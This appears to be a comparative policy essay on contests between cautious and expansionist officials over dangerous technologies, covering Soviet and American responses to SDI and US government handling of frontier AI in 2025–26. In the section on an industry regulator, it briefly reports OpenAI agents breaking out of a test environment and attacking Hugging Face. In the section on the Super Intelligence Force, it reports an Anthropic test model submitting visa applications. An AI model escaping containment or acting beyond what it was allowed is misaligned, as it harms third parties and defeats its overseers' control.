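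By the summer of 1988, the X-ray laser faced budget cuts. Heppenheimer reports in *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab* that Teller took Wood to the White House that same summer to tell Reagan about a newer idea, Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small rocket interceptors that needed no nuclear explosion. SDI as a whole moved from beam weapons to these interceptors around 1989, as officials recognised how far beam weapons were from being ready.

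Designers could only develop a bomb-pumped laser by exploding bombs, so the end of American nuclear testing removed whatever prospect the laser had left. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, contributed to that end. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) describes how he arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in July 1986. Opposition in the Politburo was strong, but the Americans were taking measurements before opponents could stop them. The seismologists' success showed that inspectors could verify a test ban and revived support for one in Congress, which in 1992 set a date for American testing to end.

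### What the Soviet design bureaus proposed

Velikhov had heard proposals like Reagan's before. Around 1980 he took part in a Central Committee review of a Soviet plan to put missile interceptors in orbit. The reviewers rejected the plan as too costly and too vulnerable. The Soviet Union had also ended a large programme of lasers for missile defence in 1978 because they did not perform well enough.

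Soon after Reagan's speech, the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission asked a group under Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official whose files also document the biological weapons cover-up.

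This did not stop the defence industry, which had welcomed SDI as a chance to advance its own projects. Some of the internal studies helped it by recommending continued research on beam weapons. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two enormous programmes, D-20 and SK-1000. They were meant to provide the technical base for a Soviet missile defence system by 1995, with no commitment to build one.

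| Programme | Approved | Lead ministry | Main contents | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Radio Industry | Ground-based defences for Moscow, other centres and missile silos | Slowed from 1987; the Moscow system entered trial service in December 1989 |
| SK-1000 | July 1985 | General Machine Building | Space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons, plus nearly all Soviet launchers and satellites | Work on beam weapons apparently ended in 1987 |
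| Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction") | August 1987 | General Machine Building | Changes to missiles to help them get through a defence | Mostly stayed on paper as contingency plans |
| Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") | Summer 1987 | Radio Industry | Weapons to attack the satellites of a defence | One anti-satellite system entered service in April 1991 |

Much of this work predated SK-1000. The programme included the Mir space station and the Energiya-Buran launcher and shuttle, and Podvig thinks the ministries put them under the anti-SDI heading to get more reliable funding. Officials who worried that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely had no alternative to offer to the industry's plan.

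The industry also benefited from a fear that Americans mostly failed to notice. Westwick shows that many Soviet officials expected that a laser able to destroy missiles could also strike Soviet territory from orbit, with almost no warning. A technical institute under the Ministry of General Machine Building was a main source of these ideas, but the sceptical scientists spread them too. In 1984 a study group under Velikhov's colleague Roald Sagdeev published a chapter on attacking ground targets from space. In March 1986 a panel of American physicists told the State Department that such attacks were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Reagan gave Gorbachev a similar assurance that October, but the Soviet side did not believe it.

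### Velikhov's cheaper answer

Velikhov and his colleagues argued that the Soviet Union did not need to copy SDI because it could defeat the American system. Missiles could spin to spread a laser's heat, finish burning their fuel sooner, or release decoys. Engineers also studied a heavy missile with eight separate second stages, so that a defence would face many targets early in the flight. Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union could frustrate SDI for a tenth of what the Americans spent on it.

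Soviet estimates in the Katayev papers appear to support his view, putting the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 per cent of D-20's and less than 1 per cent of SK-1000's. The second figure understates the relative cost, since SK-1000's total included a space station and a shuttle that the government was building anyway. Both figures also exclude the changes to the missiles. Still, most of the countermeasures used proven technology, and the American physicists had independently reached a similar view of the balance between attack and defence.

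Velikhov had unusually good access to Gorbachev. They were friends from their student days, and Velikhov went with him to London in 1984. But Velikhov's argument seems to have had little effect on the decision of July 1985. It became influential only after Gorbachev began talks with Reagan at Geneva that November and had a use for it. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?"

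Skif-DM, a test platform for a space-based laser, illustrates the change. In 1985 the government ordered the industry to launch it as early as 1986, even if it was little more than a mock-up. By February 1987 it had become an embarrassment because Gorbachev was trying to get space weapons banned, and officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch itself only at the last moment. On 15 May the rocket worked, but the spacecraft failed to reach orbit and fell into the Pacific. Work on its successor had stopped by September, though nobody formally cancelled that project.

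### Untying the package

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons as part of a package that required Reagan to promise to stay within the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years. The 1972 treaty allowed each side 100 ground-based interceptors at a single site. Reagan refused, and complained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the focus of the package was "killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative." Westwick points out that this Soviet fixation only gave the Americans more leverage, by making an unproven technology look valuable.

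On 26 February 1987 the Politburo separated medium-range missiles in Europe from the rest of its arms-control package and offered an agreement on them alone. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, is often credited with this change. Gorbachev had released him from internal exile the previous December. At a forum in Moscow in mid-February, Sakharov called SDI a "Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around, and argued that Moscow should stop letting SDI block missile cuts. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) quotes Gorbachev as saying that he discussed the forum with the Politburo before it decided. Frank von Hippel helped to organise the forum and presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev, so he is a well-placed but not neutral witness.

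Westwick calls the Sakharov story mythology. His argument is the stronger one, because Gorbachev had begun to change his position before Sakharov spoke. Politburo notes published by the National Security Archive show that by 30 October 1986 Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for further SDI research. Velikhov and Sagdeev had long been making the same technical case as Sakharov. The day before the Politburo met, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum arguing for untying the arms-control package, mainly because of public opinion in Europe and the United States. Sakharov probably made the step easier to defend, since he had designed the country's most powerful weapons and nobody at the forum rebutted him effectively.

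Podvig gives more weight to the countermeasure plans. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and industry to speed up this work, and he argues that the resulting programmes gave the leaders the confidence to reduce their missiles. But the Defence Council did not see the finished plans until July 1987, five months after the Politburo had untied the package. The plans may therefore better explain why Gorbachev kept to his decision than why he made it.

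The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December eliminated about 2,700 missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, stress that the Soviet military lost some of its most advanced weapons, especially the Oka missile. The separate talks on intercontinental missiles took longer. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union effectively dropped missile defence as an issue at the December summit, but Westwick finds it kept linking missile defence to intercontinental missiles until 1989. Even then, the foreign minister, Shevardnadze, gave up the link without the approval of the agency heads who normally settled such positions.

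The defence industry still won some disputes. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end an anti-satellite project called IS-MU in order to strengthen its position in the talks. The industry argued that the country might need the system against SDI, and it entered service in April 1991.

### How Reagan and Gorbachev received technical doubt

Reagan had committed himself publicly to SDI, and Teller could reach him directly. Woodruff's doubts reached no further than Keyworth and Nitze, and he depended on a director who also had to protect the laboratory's standing with its sponsors. The Physical Society had made its doubts public by April 1987, but Teller kept his access and returned to the White House a year later to propose another weapon.

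Gorbachev heard doubts about SDI from Velikhov, a friend whose position in the Academy did not depend on the missile ministries. Velikhov's group also worked closely with American physicists, who had no reason to please a Soviet design bureau. Before the forum, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested to Sakharov that Reagan's successors would abandon SDI because they could not afford it. The KGB recorded the conversation and gave Gorbachev a partial transcript, so he received sceptical opinions through surveillance as well.

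Gorbachev also had an easier decision than Reagan. He had to decide whether to fear another country's weapon, and the sceptics' advice allowed him to pursue the arms cuts he wanted. To side with the sceptics, Reagan would have had to doubt his own project and give up a hope of ending the nuclear threat. In July 1985, when the same kind of advice was inconvenient, Gorbachev's government approved the industry's programmes anyway. His openness to Velikhov is therefore a weaker sign of respect for evidence than it first seems.

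### Whether money decided the Soviet outcome

Many people believe that SDI helped to end the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a race it could not afford. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, gives a milder version of this view in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, where he says he always felt that the programme had played some role. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* notes that Gorbachev and his advisers denied being overawed by American military power. Yonas and the Soviet leaders had equal reason to favour their own accounts.

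Podvig's evidence is better than either side's recollections. Most of the projects in D-20 and SK-1000 existed before SDI, few of the new ones got beyond plans on paper, and he finds no sign that the Soviet reply added measurably to the burden of military spending. In the Katayev papers, efficiency and the transfer of resources to civilian use became prominent only around 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Soviet figures on military costs are unreliable, so he judges the scale of the effort mainly by flight tests and hardware.

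Low spending does not settle the matter, though, because a government that could not afford to match SDI would also have spent little. Soviet leaders were already extremely worried about military spending, and Gorbachev was arguing about cost when he spoke of a tenth of the American investment. Concern about cost probably made Velikhov's advice more attractive and helped determine which projects survived. But the documents fit poorly with the stronger claim that the expense of SDI forced Gorbachev to make concessions. His government approved the costly programmes in 1985, when it saw no alternative, and let much of the work lapse once it had one.

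The cheaper approach did not end the competition either. One countermeasure project was a gliding warhead that could manoeuvre through the atmosphere to avoid missile defences. Soviet engineers flew it twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in February 2004 as part of its answer to a new American missile defence plan.

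## Advanced AI inside the US government, 2025–26

Private companies build the most capable American AI models, with their own staff and their investors' money. The disputes inside the Trump administration have therefore been about how much control the state should take over a technology it does not own. Reactor licensing is the closest of the earlier cases because utilities owned the plants, but they needed the Atomic Energy Commission's permission to run them. No federal law requires a licence to release an AI model. The cautious group has wanted the government to examine new models before their public release, and the expansionist group has wanted to leave the companies mostly alone. No senior official in the published accounts has asked for development to stop.

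The closest thing to a state AI programme is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Trump launched it in November 2025 to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of the department's laboratories, including Livermore and Los Alamos, and to train AI models for research. In June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), he also directed the department to apply AI to national security through the mission, partly by working with companies. The mission is much more modest than the single government AI project that some people outside the administration have proposed. The main disputes in Washington have been about AI companies' models.

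### Mythos and the cancelled order

Trump began his second term with two venture capitalists in charge of AI policy, David Sacks as "czar" and Sriram Krishnan as senior adviser. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press) notes that their expertise was in investment, not the technical evaluation of models. Both have since stepped down. Sacks left his post in March 2026 but became co-chair of a White House council of technology advisers and could still phone the President.

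Anthropic's model Mythos changed some officials' minds that spring. It could find weaknesses in software, which made it useful for both attacking and defending computer systems. The Daily Beast, summarising a Politico report in late May, wrote that officials knew about the model in February and were worried about critical infrastructure by its release in April. A senior official called the model a "red flashing light" that led to days of round-the-clock calls, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times), a September article by two Wall Street Journal reporters. The article is the fullest account of the dispute, but most of its sources are unnamed.

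A White House team spent months negotiating an executive order with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The order would have asked companies to let the government review new models before releasing them to the public. Compliance would have been voluntary, but an official told Politico that the companies had all agreed to it. On 21 May, hours before Trump was due to sign, Sacks called him to pass on the industry's concerns and persuaded him to drop the order. According to the same official, Sacks had previously supported the work.

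When Sacks cited the industry's concerns about an order the industry had accepted, he may have been speaking for different companies. The negotiations had been with three developers, but the executives who later lobbied Trump against oversight were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk.

The call surprised and displeased Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who feared that attacks using AI could cause havoc in the banking system. They urged Trump to reconsider, and within two weeks he signed a slimmer version.

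### The June orders and the export directive

The order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), set up a voluntary arrangement. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design the arrangement. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which already had a centre for testing models, but did not have to share control with it.

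The cautious group could therefore see new models early but had no power to refuse one. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing. It also calls for more cybersecurity staff through the Tech Force hiring scheme, which had hired only ten people since December, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

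Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, which told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the memo also told them to help guard those models against foreign theft. The two documents are compatible, because the first dealt with releasing models to the public and the second with bringing them into government. Several officials were apparently cautious about public release while wanting to expand government use.

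On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further than the voluntary arrangement, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

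This did not formally break the June order, which had said only that its own section created no licences. But it made the reviews less voluntary in practice, because a company that has seen the government force a rival's best models off the market has a strong reason to take part. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the reviews, so outsiders cannot easily tell how they now work.

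### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. It had asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

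NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into a general rule. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, stop them from using it, or substantially change it without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* summarises this as never letting a vendor shut off an AI system. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum does not name Anthropic.

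The same memorandum lets agency heads waive the contract ban for up to a year where national security requires it, for example to test a model, share intelligence about threats or keep a critical system running. They must report each waiver to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. The waiver provision suggests that the security agencies did not want to lose useful models over a contract dispute. The NSA had a particular reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, since it could hardly judge how dangerous the company's models were without access to them.

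The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same argument could apply to almost any company that keeps updating its products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the ruling still stood in the middle of that month.

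### The industry-funded regulator

In the months after the dispute over the May order, Wiles, Bessent and others met almost daily to discuss the risks and possible safeguards. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents, acting together, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack made officials worry about models escaping control as well as criminals misusing them. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with the companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were calling its strategy "ad-hoc".

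Demis Hassabis of Google proposed an industry-funded regulator to set standards and prevent harm. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms oversee themselves. Many executives supported the idea, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told Trump that they did not. They asked who would choose the regulator's members and argued that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up.

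The objection about concentrated power is reasonable, because established companies often benefit from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion in September, saying that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". But the objectors had commercial interests too, since Zuckerberg and Musk ran rival AI developers and Huang sold chips to the whole industry.

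A chief of staff normally controls access to the president, but Wiles could not control who reached Trump by phone. Some officials told companies that it was hard to agree on a policy when the industry was divided and its chief executives went directly to the President. On 14 September Trump said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". A few hours later he phoned Huang, who was on stage with Sacks at a recording of the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Trump assured the audience that robots would not take over.

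Some of Sacks's colleagues suspected he had a financial motive and privately looked into his businesses. Government ethics officials had made his firm sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings when he became czar. AI companies and their executives have also given generously to Trump's causes. The OpenAI executive Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and Huang contributed to the new White House ballroom. Donations do not explain the outcome well, though, because leaders on both sides of the argument about regulation had given money or attended fundraisers. Trump had also said for some time that the country had to beat China.

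### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, Trump brought chief executives to the White House to sign a voluntary safety accord under which outside auditors would assess their systems. He called it "morally binding". The Associated Press places this and his other policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and publicly warned about AI's dangers. Officials had also discussed a new AI czar and a task force, but *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that neither was clearly a priority.

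Five days later Trump announced both. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group has no legal powers (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

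The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* cites a White House account that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The leaders divided the work. Michael took charge of a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Kupor took critical infrastructure, and Ferguson took law enforcement.

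They also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Those bodies can enforce existing laws, but the accord is not a law.

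The Force also commissioned a study of AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead the study, according to a Reuters summary, CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The best-known opponent of oversight inside the President's circle will therefore describe the risks on which the case for oversight depends. Given his past investments, this falls well short of an independent assessment. But because the result will be partly his, Sacks will find it harder to overturn it afterwards with a telephone call.

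In the following weeks the cautious group lost one of its main sponsors, Wiles. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026), the Force was to report to Trump and Wiles. On 6 November the White House (2026) announced that Stephen Miller would replace Wiles as chief of staff, and he took over three days later. *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (Whisnant, 2026) does not connect the change with AI, and how the change will affect AI policy is still unclear. Miller inherits a formal role, because the June order requires the agencies that design the model reviews to consult the chief of staff.

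Whisnant notes that Republicans had just lost control of Congress in the midterm elections. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings and demand documents about the reviews. They could give the cautious group a sponsor whom Trump cannot dismiss.

The Force has kept working since Wiles left. On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about such threats was due to expire in December.

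The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company promised to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the later date, they will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance. These promises are more specific than any the cautious group had obtained before. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the White House statement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

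### The testing centre at the Commerce Department

The struggle most directly affects a small centre that tests AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under President Biden it was the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of Trump's second term. It is now CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its title. A September order told departments to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

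A former Anthropic researcher had been the centre's director for only a few days when the White House asked him to resign in April 2026. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times), a June Wall Street Journal report that relies mainly on unnamed sources. The director's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as acting director.

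In May White House officials made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company. In June Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the new executive order. Congress began asking about this in August. The centre had not resumed publishing by early November, three months after the order's 60-day deadline.

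Some of this was a turf dispute. Officials who resented Cairncross's growing influence thought the June order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. Sacks warned that overzealous testing could delay new models, whoever ran it. OpenAI lobbied for the centre to have more money and responsibility. A developer may well prefer a civilian tester it already knows to a security agency that could secretly declare its model dangerous.

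The White House has also taken more direct control of the centre's staff. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Lutnick had invited Kratsios to help run the centre about six months earlier. An unnamed White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked people at the centre to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff.

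Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that putting Clayton and Michael in charge treats safety as a national security matter, to be decided in secret, and neglects consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others think being closer to Trump could raise the centre's standing and perhaps its budget. This argument has some merit, because an office that the President's advisers never consult has little influence, however independent it is. The centre was also never very independent of the government, because it belonged to a department whose job is to promote American business.

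So far, events fit the critics' fears better. As the White House took more control, the centre lost its permanent leadership and its public voice, and its budget in November was still $10 million. But it has kept some of its work. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that reviews managed within the Commerce Department had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Officials may be reading careful but unpublished assessments.

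Without publication, outside researchers cannot check the centre's methods. Such checks matter because there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world, as Sayash Kapoor, who studies them, points out. An evaluator who checks only that an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way. Private evaluation firms are a poor substitute for a public tester because AI companies can limit their access or stop using them.

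### Who stands where

Reports agree about Sacks but not about everyone else.

| Official | Late May (The Daily Beast, from Politico) | September (Hindustan Times) | October (Curi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Wants less regulation | Urges a light touch | Wary of slowdowns and new rules |
| Wiles | "On the fence", though one official calls her more hawkish | Pushes for more scrutiny | Encourages some oversight |
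| Bessent | "On the fence" | Pushes for more scrutiny | Encourages some oversight |
| Cairncross | Caught in the middle | Pushes for more scrutiny | Not placed |
| Pete Hegseth, Secretary of Defense | Thinks the draft order too weak | Not placed | Not placed |
| Michael | More cautious than Sacks | Not placed | Close to Sacks |

Michael's position is the least clear. Politico's sources grouped him with Hegseth among officials who feared that China or other rivals would exploit AI. Curi groups him with Sacks, as someone who worries that regulation or a slowdown would reduce competition among the leading companies. The two views are compatible, since an official can want to keep models away from China and also want American companies to build them quickly. Laird similarly combined two positions in 1969, when he gave up biological weapons partly to protect chemical ones. Michael may also have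 changed his mind, or one of the reports may be wrong.

The White House denies that there is a rift. A spokesperson said in May that the President's team was "united". Kupor told Curi in October that there was "no daylight" between the President and anyone else on the need to win the AI race, but he said in the same interview that people had different views "and that's totally fine".

The texts of the June order and memorandum are public, as are the Force's membership and the dates in the accord. Sacks has said publicly that existing product liability and fraud laws are largely enough for now, so evidence of his general position does not depend on leaks. Accounts of the 21 May telephone call, the daily meetings, the lobbying against Hassabis's regulator and the reasons for the director's removal come mainly from unnamed people. Politico and the Journal both reported the call, but they may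 have spoken to the same officials. Many of those officials seem to have been on the side that lost in May, and they had a motive to make Sacks look underhand. The reports are probably reliable about the order of events but less so about why people acted as they did.

### Similar disputes in China

Much less is reliably known about disputes inside the Chinese government, whose officials rarely brief journalists against one another. Some of the best public evidence comes from changes to its rules for generative AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published a draft that would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Six other bodies, including the economic planning commission and the ministries for science and industry, joined it in issuing the final version that July. That version asked companies only to take effective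 measures to improve the data, and it exempted systems they did not offer to the public. Agencies that wanted faster development probably helped to soften the rules, but the texts do not record who argued for what. The rules also mostly concerned what chatbots may tell the public, so they reveal little about how Chinese officials weigh the dangers of frontier models.

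## What decided the contests

Cautious groups clearly won only one of the seven contests, the one over American biological weapons. They got part of what they wanted on reactor safety and in the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Missile defence has two rows because the American and Soviet governments made their decisions separately.

| Case | Who wanted what | Perceived rival | Access to the leader | Independent assessment | Secrecy | Outcome | Was the decision carried out? |
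|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Groves and most advisers: use without warning. Chicago scientists: a demonstration or warning first | Germany at first, later the Soviet Union | Stimson and Groves had it; the petitioners did not | None | Extreme | Objectors lost | Yes |
| American hydrogen bomb | Strauss, Teller, McMahon: an urgent programme. Advisory committee: no such programme | Soviet Union | Better for the supporters | Partial; nobody checked the design | Very high | Committee overruled | Yes, after the first design failed |
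| Reactor safety | Shaw and the commissioners: the breeder and quick licences. Staff and laboratory experts: more tests, stricter rules | None abroad | Better for Shaw until 1973 | Outside critics, from 1971 | Moderate | Modest new rules, then a separate regulator | Yes |
| American biological weapons | Joint Chiefs: keep an arsenal. Laird and most agencies: defence only | Soviet Union | Both sides had it | Science advisers' study | High | Programme ended | Mostly; the CIA kept a small store |
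| Soviet biological weapons | Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and the managers: expand. Foreign Ministry, 1990: admit a little | United States | Managers had it | None | Extreme | Grew for most of two decades | Managers delayed or ignored orders to stop |
| X-ray laser (US) | Teller: promote it. Woodruff: correct the claims | Soviet Union | Teller had it; Woodruff did not | Physical Society, 1987 | High | Critics lost the early rounds | Nobody ordered a stop; the work faded |
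| Reply to SDI (USSR) | Design bureaus: match it. Velikhov: cheap countermeasures | United States | Both sides had it | Velikhov's group | High | Matching approved in 1985, mostly dropped from 1987 | Mostly; an anti-satellite weapon survived |
| Advanced AI (US) | Wiles, Bessent: review new models. Sacks, some executives: a light touch | China | Both sides had it | None published since June 2026 | Growing | Undecided | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

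Officials obeyed orders to build more reliably than orders to stop. Truman's vague instruction of 1950 led to a working device in under three years. The CIA kept germs that Nixon had banned, and Soviet managers missed the Politburo's deadlines for destroying theirs. The main exception is the Soviet response to SDI, where the ministries let much of an approved programme lapse once Gorbachev lost interest.

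### Eight possible explanations

No condition fits every case. Having a sponsor with authority over the decision comes closest, but even that has an awkward exception. If a case is missing from a row below, it does not clearly test that row's condition.

| Condition | Side it should help | Fits | Does not fit | Advanced AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feared rival | Expansionist | Hydrogen bomb, Soviet biological weapons, X-ray laser | Manhattan Project, reactors, American biological weapons, reply to SDI after 1986 | Both sides cite China |
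| A sponsor outside the programme | Whichever side has one | Manhattan Project, hydrogen bomb, American and Soviet biological weapons, X-ray laser, reply to SDI | Reactors in 1972 | Wiles and Bessent rescued a weaker order; Wiles has left her post |
| Control of the technical estimate | Whichever side has it | Manhattan Project, reactors before 1972, Soviet biological weapons, X-ray laser | Hydrogen bomb, American biological weapons, reply to SDI in 1985 | The White House has tightened its hold on the testing centre |
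| A weak case for usefulness | Cautious | American biological weapons, reply to SDI after 1986 | Hydrogen bomb, Soviet biological weapons, X-ray laser | No test; both sides think AI useful |
| A new leader | Cautious | American biological weapons, reactors in 1973 | Manhattan Project, Soviet biological weapons under Gorbachev, reply to SDI in 1985 | Trump's return favoured a light touch at first |
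| An outside shock | Cautious | American biological weapons, reactors after 1979 | Manhattan Project, hydrogen bomb, Soviet biological weapons, reply to SDI in 1983 | Helped the cautious group |
| A forced written review | Cautious | American biological weapons, reactors | Hydrogen bomb, Soviet biological weapons in 1990 | Commissioned, with Sacks in charge |
| Removal of dissenters | Expansionist | None clearly | Hydrogen bomb, reactors, X-ray laser | The testing centre lost its director, but reviews continued |

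Fear of a rival helped to start several programmes, but it does not reliably predict who won the later arguments. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had disappeared, and Shaw prevailed for years without a foreign rival. Truman thought he had no choice because the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb, but Nixon's staff in 1969 and Velikhov in the 1980s argued that a country could answer a rival's weapon without copying it. Offering an alternative to the new weapon does not guarantee success, since the advisory committee of 1949 lost despite proposing the existing stock of atomic bombs as a substitute.

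Senator Baker, who was outside the agency, tried to take safety research away from Shaw and failed. Dixy Lee Ray, who ran the agency, succeeded. Laird similarly ran the department that owned the biological weapons. A sponsor above the programme therefore seems to be more useful to a cautious group than one outside it.

Explaining the outcomes by the sponsor's power risks being circular, because it is easy to call sponsors powerful after they have won. An observer judging by formal powers could have picked out Laird and Ray beforehand, but would also have picked Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and had the support of a majority of its members, yet lost once the decision moved to the White House.

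Expansionist groups succeeded with less authority. McMahon could not order anyone to build a bomb, and Sacks had already left his post when he talked Trump out of the May order. Perhaps they needed less because both men wanted the president to let something continue, which takes less authority than making an agency stop.

The hydrogen bomb is also the clearest case in which control of the technical estimates did not decide the outcome, because it was approved even though the government's official technical advisers opposed it. Moscow likewise approved the design bureaus' plans in 1985 despite the doubts of Velikhov's group. Control of the estimates seems to have mattered most when it kept questions from coming up. Shaw's office kept questions about the Idaho results from coming up for a while, and Soviet secrecy did the same for biological weapons for nearly twenty years.

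The two biological weapons programmes come closest to a controlled comparison. Officials in both capitals argued that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, but only in Washington did agencies outside the military make the same argument. The comparison is only suggestive, because the governments differed in many other ways, but it shows that a weapon's low value will not end a programme by itself. The X-ray laser programme also survived for years without a proven military use.

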